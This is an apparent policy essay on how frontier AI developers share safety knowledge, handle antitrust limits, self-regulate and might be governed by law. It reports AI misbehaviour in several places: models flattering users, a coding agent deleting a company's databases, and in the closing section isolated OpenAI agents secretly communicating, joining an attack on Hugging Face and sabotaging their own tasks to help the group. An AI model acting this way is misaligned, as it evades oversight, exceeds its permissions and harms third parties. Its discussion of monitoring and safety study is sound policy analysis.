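Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most respects. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including planning terrorist attacks. Nearly every model from both companies sometimes flattered users or went along with their delusions. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's, but worse than o3 at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70%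 of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and got more wrong.

A rival has the skill to find faults and, unlike Gujarat's auditors, no reason to hide them, though it may have a reason to exaggerate them. Anthropic also warned that the comparison wasn't exact, because it knew its own models better and had developed its tests on them. The results came too late to be much use to customers, because OpenAI had replaced its main models with GPT-5 by the time the companies published in late August.

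Commercial rivalry nearly interfered with sharing safety knowledge. That August, *WIRED* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude and accused OpenAI's engineers of breaking terms that bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

Developers also share safety knowledge through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but Felstead notes that they have published very little about how this works. Copying by Chinese companies gave them a stronger commercial reason to cooperate, and Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be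 AI giant* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to counter it by April 2026.

Much safety research is public. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere jointly urged developers to keep models' chains of thought readable enough to monitor. Anthropic released Petri, a tool that anyone can use to automatically search any model for misbehaviour.

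Information about incidents spreads less reliably. Other developers could learn a lot from METR and Redwood's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had chosen to invite them in. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary with the names removed. A yearly summary would have come too late for TWA's pilots, who needed United's warning within six weeks.

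A draft federal bill from June 2026 would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). By November, one of the bill's two sponsors was reworking a later bill to widen incident reporting, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither roundup mentions a duty to share warnings with other developers.

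### What stays secret

Developers say little about how they train their models, how much computing power they use and what their unreleased models can do. Some of what they withhold bears directly on safety. OpenAI has hidden the raw chain of thought of its reasoning models from customers since 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A rival testing those models as an ordinary customer therefore can't read the chain of thought that OpenAI's own monitors use.

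Some secrets protect the public. A full description of how someone got past a filter on biological weapons would help the next attacker until developers had fixed the flaw. Companies also have a legal reason to stay quiet, since a frank account of a near miss could become evidence in a lawsuit. Delaying publication addresses the first problem and legal protection addresses the second, but a company that stays quiet to keep its lead will need some other incentive to share.

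### Where antitrust law draws the line

Companies also say they fear antitrust law. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of legal action may deter them, even where their fears are exaggerated, and quotes Anthropic's 2024 request for guidance on what cooperation the law allows.

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn some kinds outright, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Companies and their managers can face criminal charges, and anyone they injure can sue for three times the loss.

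Developers who warn each other about a new jailbreak can still decide for themselves what to build, what to charge and when to release it, but an agreement to delay removes that last choice. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could view a joint slowdown as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A safety motive might not protect the agreement. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that low bids led to dangerous work, but the court held that they couldn't defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was bad for safety.

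Sharing can be a way to avoid competing on safety. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had agreed to share patents on the equipment without charging royalties. The department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing it and to install it only on dates they had all accepted. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. An AI developer may likewise invest less in developing safety methods if it knows its rivals will get every one.

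In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their statement covered technical matters, such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it, and didn't extend to prices, costs, output or business plans. Reports of AI vulnerabilities and misuse resemble that technical information, while release dates, training budgets and the pace of development resemble the business information the statement left out.

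The outgoing Biden administration withdrew wider guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentator's newsletter, the agencies asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by the summer.

### Who thinks an exemption is needed

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September 2026 that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no antitrust waiver to do so. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he cited the airlines as a precedent. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver, but he and Lehane may not disagree about the law. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI's talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a joint slowdown, whereas Amodei also wants developers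 to coordinate on the pace of development.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, thinks existing law leaves room for safety cooperation. He said in September that the department was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance to cover AI, and that it would meet with any frontier developer that had a concern, though none had asked for a meeting. But by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

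The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is more hostile. He told an audience in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way to keep out competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share that worry. The worry is reasonable, because a company that helps write a safety test has some influence over when a rival's model can pass it.

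OpenAI's position looks sound for exchanges of threat information. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden and is skeptical of exemptions, also says that the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. But Mondaq points out that official guidance can't stop private parties from suing, and only Congress can remove that risk.

### The Banks–Schiff exemption

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed such a law in July 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) would let companies share information or help one another in good faith to deal with listed dangers. These include chemical, biological and cyber weapons, loss of control over an AI, dangerous self-improvement, and theft by China and certain other countries.

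Besides letting companies share information, the amendment would let them coordinate to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. They would first have to send the attorney general a written notice naming the danger and the scope of the restriction, but they wouldn't need approval. The attorney general could ask a court to stop them, and if someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for safety.

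The government would have to keep the notices from the public, so customers might never learn of an agreed delay. The clause that expressly rules out price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets applies to exchanges of information but not to joint delays. The requirement that safety be the companies' only purpose should still rule out most abuses, but extending the clause to delays would be simple.

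Ten days later the senators introduced a separate bill. Their press release, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The release describes sharing threat information and coordinating defences, but doesn't mention joint delays. Google and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, backed the bill.

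*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the exemption will survive. Congressional leaders hadn't released the final text by 4 December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, published that day, described the chip-export measures they had cleared for the bill but didn't mention the exemption. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the exemption is very likely to become law if it stays in the bill.

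### A protocol that could start now

Developers could share most of the knowledge that matters for safety without waiting for Congress to act. The arrangement below borrows from aviation and software security, and its time limits are suggestions.

| What to share | With whom | How fast | Under what protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack in progress, an attempted theft or an AI agent out of control | Anyone at risk, other developers' security teams and the government | Within 24 hours | Existing law on cyber threats; Justice Department guidance for other dangers |
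| Near misses and minor failures | A neutral body, which removes names and warns every developer | Report in 10 days, warning in another 10 | No penalty for promptly reporting an honest mistake |
| A fault in a rival's model | That rival first, then the public | Immediately, with publication after 90 days | A standing licence to test for safety |
| Safety methods and tests | Everyone | When a model that relies on them is released | Free use of any patents |
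| Unreleased capabilities, training plans and release dates | Outside evaluators or the government, but not rivals | When they ask | Confidentiality agreements |

The neutral body should have no power to punish developers and shouldn't depend on them for money. The Frontier Model Forum does depend on their money, since its members are the companies that would be reporting. The government could host the body instead. An executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a voluntary clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, which could also take reports of near misses if officials kept those reports away from enforcement staff.

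Before starting, developers could describe the scheme to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Mondaq recommends defining any collaboration narrowly, limiting sensitive exchanges and leaving each company to make its own decisions. In practice, a safety engineer who receives a warning shouldn't pass it to the people who plan product launches, and no developer should promise the others a particular response.

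Confidential reports can't also be used to rank developers publicly, because if customers punished a developer for every near miss it reported, it would soon report fewer. Near misses should therefore stay anonymous, while serious incidents that harm outsiders should be public, with the company's name attached. Aviation makes much the same division. NASA protects pilots who report close calls, but investigators publish the causes of crashes.

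Warnings should also reach developers outside the Forum, whose members didn't include xAI or any Chinese company when Felstead listed them. Developers have good reason to keep details of a new attack from people who might use it, but much less reason to hide that a common training method makes models cheat or evade monitoring. Publishing that warning would protect users of DeepSeek's models as well as users of their own.

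## Setting a common minimum standard

Rewards for safety improve only the developers they reach, and the public also bears the risk from the rest. Competition is fairly good at correcting faults that annoy customers. When a new model proves unreliable, its maker hurries to fix it, and rivals with the same fault come under pressure to do the same. Precautions that customers never see spread much more slowly. Meta, for example, published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, and only when the Seoul deadline arrived.

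A hypothetical example shows why the most careless developer matters so much. Suppose nine developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, and a tenth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is then 17.8%. If competition cut the risk from each of the nine to 0.1% but didn't affect the tenth, the overall chance would fall to 10.8%. A rule that only brought the tenth down to 1% would reduce it slightly more, to 9.6%. Doing both would reduce it to 1.9%.

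Governments can impose a minimum standard, but industries have also set their own, usually after a disaster at one company threatened the rest. American nuclear operators and chemical makers both did so, with very different results.

### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced a similar fault 18 months earlier and recovered in time, but no effective warning had reached Three Mile Island. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

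Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. Roughly every two years, a team of about 20 people, some on loan from other operators, spends about two weeks at each plant. They watch staff work, inspect equipment and question managers. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO employs several hundred people, compared with the six METR has inside Anthropic.

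INPO keeps the grades from the public, but it has shown them to the operators' chief executives, plant by plant, at a closed annual meeting. Joseph Rees's study of the industry, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how strongly those executives felt about doing badly in front of their peers. They also had reason to worry about whoever had the lowest grades, because a second accident might have ended the whole industry and because federal law makes every operator help pay for a serious accident at anyone's reactor. An operator could now owe more than $150 million for each reactor it runs.

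The grades affect insurance too. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that the utilities own, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. Trout's proposed mutual for AI developers would resemble it.

INPO depends on the power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. The Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, shows how much. INPO repeatedly criticised the plant's management in the 1980s, and its operator, Philadelphia Electric, promised improvements that didn't last. In March 1987, the NRC learned that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO rejected Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan, which concentrated on those staff, and in early 1988 it told the company's directors that the real failure was in senior management. The president and the chairman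 left within months, and the NRC allowed the plant to start up again in 1989.

Disapproval from other operators failed to change Philadelphia Electric for years, and started to work once the plant was shut and earning nothing. But INPO was also able to tell a company's directors, on behalf of their whole industry, that their executives were the problem, which a regulator would have found difficult.

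Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to one or two in 1990. INPO can't take all the credit, since the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Nobody can isolate INPO's effect by comparing members with non-members, because every operator joined. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the plant for years.

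### Responsible Care and the missing inspectors

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 by adopting Responsible Care, a programme that had started in Canada. Members had to accept codes of practice, including ones on preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and transporting chemicals safely. During the programme's first decade, companies assessed their own progress. The association didn't require outside inspections and isn't known to have expelled a member for falling short.

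Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Federal law requires these plants to report the toxic chemicals they release, so King and Lenox had figures for both members and non-members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry.

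Companies that joined tended to pollute more than those that didn't. After the programme began, members didn't reduce their pollution faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they reduced it more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is difficult without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without reducing its pollution.

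Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger re-examined the question in 2013, using data from 1988 to 2001 and methods that accounted for the kind of company that joins. Their findings on pollution were worse for the programme than King and Lenox's. Members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. But they also found that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants.

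This is probably because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A voluntary scheme for AI might similarly do more about failures that embarrass developers, like the attack on Hugging Face, than about misuse that nobody traces back to them.

In the mid-2000s the association began requiring members to have independent auditors certify them. King and Lenox's conclusion therefore applies to the programme as it was in the 1990s.

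### Why one scheme worked better

Both schemes followed a disaster that threatened a whole industry's future and left executives fearing another. In both, senior executives met to discuss progress, and both industries had federal regulators. These conditions are therefore not enough to make such a scheme work.

Chemical executives heard their rivals describe their own progress, with no evidence that anyone else had checked. INPO's members saw grades from people who had spent two weeks in the plant. A bad grade also cost the operator money through its insurance, and the regulator could read INPO's reports and close a plant. Chemical regulators played no comparable part in Responsible Care. Nuclear operators had to join INPO because they needed the insurance, while most of the companies in King and Lenox's sample stayed outside Responsible Care.

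Two industries are too few to prove that these conditions matter, but there is other evidence on penalties. In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared programmes run by four trade associations. The forestry programme, which did expel members, tended to attract cleaner companies, while Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones.

One of INPO's advantages is hard to reproduce. In its early years, most nuclear utilities were regional monopolies, so they could show each other their failings without losing customers. AI developers can't do this because they compete with each other. Airlines also compete and still share safety data, but they remove the names first, whereas INPO's pressure on executives depends on naming plants.

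### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American body, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google.

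Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry sets up to write and enforce rules for its members. FINRA is private and funded by its members, but the law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it, and an expelled firm can't stay in business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. FINRA, its predecessor and the SEC all failed to discover Bernard Madoff's fraud, despite examining his brokerage for years.

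The AI version so far has no government overseer like the SEC. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has said how it would punish a member.

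The planned body doesn't appear to have launched by early December, although accounts of its progress differ and some treat it as already existing. The latest published target for its launch is the end of 2026 or early 2027, and its name is tentative.

Without a law behind it, the authority's heaviest penalty would be expulsion, which deters developers only if they value membership enough. In the earlier worked example, a developer with a hasty rival gained 7.9 from being hasty too, on a scale where the prize is 100. Membership would therefore have to be worth about 8% of the prize to deter that developer, or 16% if inspectors caught only half of the offenders. It won't be worth that much if it offers only a badge that few customers recognise, but it might be if insurers refused to cover non-members' models, as they do with non-members' nuclear plants, or if governments bought only from members.

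The planned founders are the three companies with the best grades in the AI Safety Index, so unless the authority expands, it would bind the companies that need it least. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, which have the lowest grades, are not among the founders, and the founders haven't announced who else could join or on what terms.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 goes a little further. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now makes xAI's Grok models. They promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. These promises are voluntary, and no court can enforce them.

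On 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force and agreed some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls. Those controls should stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways".
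- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for its controls. A committee of independent directors should also have met to review whether the company is complying, though here the companies only "will aim to".

These dates make the accord easier to test than most earlier pledges, because anyone will be able to see in January whether a company has named an auditor. But the companies have only four weeks to hire one, and each will choose its own, as Gujarat's factories did. Each company also seems to set its own "minimum internal standards", which would leave the accord with six minimum standards instead of a common one.

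| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes, to get insurance | No | Yes, by law | No | No |
| Who checks them? | INPO staff and other operators | The company itself | FINRA's examiners | Probably auditors the authority certifies | An auditor the company hires |
| What does a bad result cost? | Higher premiums and the anger of other operators | Nothing | Fines or expulsion from the business | Undecided | Nothing announced |
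| Which regulator backs it? | The NRC, which can close a plant | None directly | The SEC | None | A White House task force |

On most of these points, both AI schemes look more like Responsible Care than INPO. They improve on Responsible Care by bringing in outside auditors, provided the auditors are free to report what they find.

Another voluntary pledge includes some of the missing companies. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that in November ten AI companies, including Mistral and Canada's Cohere, joined six governments in a "Paris call" for common technical standards. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the pledge.

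### What the law requires, and what it might

The European Union already has a legal minimum. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models there to document them, summarise their training data and respect copyright. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model.

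These duties apply to American and Chinese developers who want European customers, which no voluntary scheme can guarantee. But their wording leaves gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that relying only on a definition of "incident" written for AI systems could defeat the purpose of making developers of general-purpose models report.

California may go further. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards. According to Random Length News, developers would need independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and a verified plan for shutting their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom had recently signed the two bills on auditors, SB 813 and AB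 1405, so part of the system for outside checks now exists. Most of the rest needs new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January.

In Congress, the most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives. Its duties increase with a developer's size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

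| Developer | Qualifies by | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

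A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, whatever the developer's size. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on new findings. Breaking an order could bring a fine of $10 million per violation per day. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, that is about 7% of daily revenue, which is enough to matter. The fine for breaking most of the other rules, $1 million a day, is less than 1%.

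The bill has two weaknesses as a minimum standard. The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could justify a great deal of danger by forecasting enormous benefits. The size tests also require both revenue and spending, so a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would avoid audits no matter how dangerous its work is.

The other main proposal came from Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government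 could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and that the developer could challenge the decision in court.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that this was the only bill with a chance before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it within a week. The senators apparently never introduced it. By late November, Cruz was talking about finding common ground in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

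Amodei's November essay offers principles for a law instead of a bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe them in detail:

1. Developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
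2. The government or testers it licenses would test every frontier model. The government could block training, internal use or release, under a procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period would limit the use of new models to improve their successors.
5. The law would moderate the pace of progress, and a model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security.

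Amodei says that no one should accept self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that didn't go along with the others could endanger the public. His second principle is also the one that would have covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened before any release.

| Measure | Could a government stop a model? | What happens to stricter state laws? | Status in early December 2026 |
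|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU market | Not applicable | In force |
| California's recommendations | Yes, in an emergency | Not applicable | Proposals |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for limited periods | It would override those on the same subjects | In committee since 23 July |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar proposal | Yes, subject to the courts | It would override them | No bill introduced, it seems |
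| Amodei's five principles | Yes, including in training | States could go further in many areas | An essay |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action on the bill since it was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. Unless it passes first, it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January. Trahan is already rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, but Obernolte hasn't yet agreed to her changes.

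Democrats will control both chambers in January, and both parties' leaders have shown interest in rules for frontier AI. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted. A federal minimum in 2027 is therefore unlikely unless the president changes his mind or another serious incident changes Republicans' minds.

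### Are the leading developers writing rules to keep rivals out?

In September, Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. Several features of frontier AI make this easy.

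Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a large company as for a small one. A $50 million programme of tests and paperwork takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million. Legislators also know much less about frontier models than the developers do, so they borrow the developers' drafts. A leading developer can then propose rules that require only what it already does. Such rules cost the leader nothing and make it no safer, but its rivals have to spend money to catch up, so the public gets less competition and little extra safety.

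Some rules could remove a whole class of competitors. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a planned bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their AI systems. A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can do this easily, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't shut down copies running on other people's machines. The rule would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from their cheapest rivals, whether or not that was the intent.

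In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) applies the charge to Anthropic. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei has only ever called for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making everyone adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already has. Events in Congress partly support his argument. Disagreements with Anthropic put the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar agreement on hold at one point, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks, which it largely practises already, and opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to halt models, which could have bound Anthropic.

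Anthropic's own draft bill is also narrower than its chief executive's essay. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override some state laws. Amodei's essay, published less than four weeks later, favoured broader powers to block models and more freedom for states.

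OpenAI's proposal has a similar gap. The company's federal framework, published in June, is built around compulsory testing by the Commerce Department's AI centre before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the testers couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Such a rule would constrain OpenAI only if the centre had enough staff to test on time.

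The usual reply to critics like Gomez is that the proposals spare small companies. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would apply to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte likewise says the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds let smaller companies avoid unnecessary red tape. A start-up with 50 employees would have little to fear from either proposal, but a company like Cohere might have more, since it would face the extra costs just as it became large enough to challenge the leaders.

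Karpf was also writing before Amodei's five principles appeared. One of them would require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is testing a 14-day period on itself. A company that only wanted to make its own practices compulsory wouldn't have asked for a longer period than the one it is testing, though an essay commits Anthropic to very little.

A rule can also serve its sponsor and still do good. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It was well placed to sell substitutes, which may have been part of its motive. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, and the ozone layer is now recovering. The concern that leading AI developers would shape a standard to suit themselves is therefore a strong reason not to let them write it, but a weak reason to have no standard. Having no standard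 also benefits particular companies, and it lets the most careless developer set the level of risk for everyone.

### Designing a standard that is harder to capture

An agency with its own testers would depend less on what developers tell it. In September, a group of civil society organisations that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they also asked for compulsory independent audits. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government-run assessments could be quicker and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess. Pay would be a difficulty, because an agency would have to hire people those developers also want.

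If developers paid for testing in proportion to their revenue, through a pool like Gujarat's, most of the disadvantage to small companies would disappear. The company earning $500 million would pay $500,000, which is the same 0.1% of revenue that the company earning $50 billion would pay.

A company's size is also a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A small company can build a dangerous model, especially by distilling a larger one, and a threshold based on revenue would miss it. Obligations based on a model's capabilities would cover that company and exempt a large company's harmless products. Size could still determine how much paperwork a developer has to file.

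Rules should set the result a developer must achieve and leave the method to the developer. A standard could require that skilled attackers fail to extract help with a biological weapon within a set number of hours, without specifying which filter to use. The publisher of an open-weight model could then try to comply by removing the dangerous knowledge from the model. If that failed, the rule would block the model for being dangerous rather than for being open.

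A federal law should let states set stricter rules, as the civil society letter, Amodei and Trahan's redraft all propose to some degree. If developers captured the federal standard, California could still require more. The drawback is that a developer might face several sets of rules, which large companies can manage more easily than small ones. Keeping liability would also help. Amodei proposes that a company that followed every rule should still pay for harm caused by its lack of reasonable care, so complying with a weak standard it had helped to write wouldn't protect it.

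If the Standards Authority goes ahead before any law is passed, its founders could adopt some of this themselves. They could admit any developer that meets the requirements, give people from outside the industry most of the seats on its board, and publish the reasons whenever it turns a company down. They could also write into its constitution that once Congress names a government agency to oversee it, that agency will approve its rules and hear appeals. The founders originally wanted federal oversight, so they would give up little by agreeing to this now.

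## Slowing down without handing the lead to a rival

A law can require developers to test every model and still fail to protect people if models improve faster than evaluators learn to test them. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if a new set of tests takes six months to build, models can handle tasks 2.8 times as long by the time the tests are ready. If the doubling took eight months, they could handle tasks 1.7 times as long.

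OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company built after the attack on Hugging Face. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. That can be too late to prevent damage, since the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's databases took nine seconds. Monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses, which gives a developer in a hurry a reason to do less of it.

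Pacing AI development would give the people who check it time to catch up. Nobody would have to switch off an existing model. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today.

In 2023, Amodei thought calls for a pause made little sense because developers had no good use for the extra time. Models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can investigate. He now believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

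### The incidents of 2026

In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*. Some agents ran experiments that hurt their own chances of success in order to help the group.

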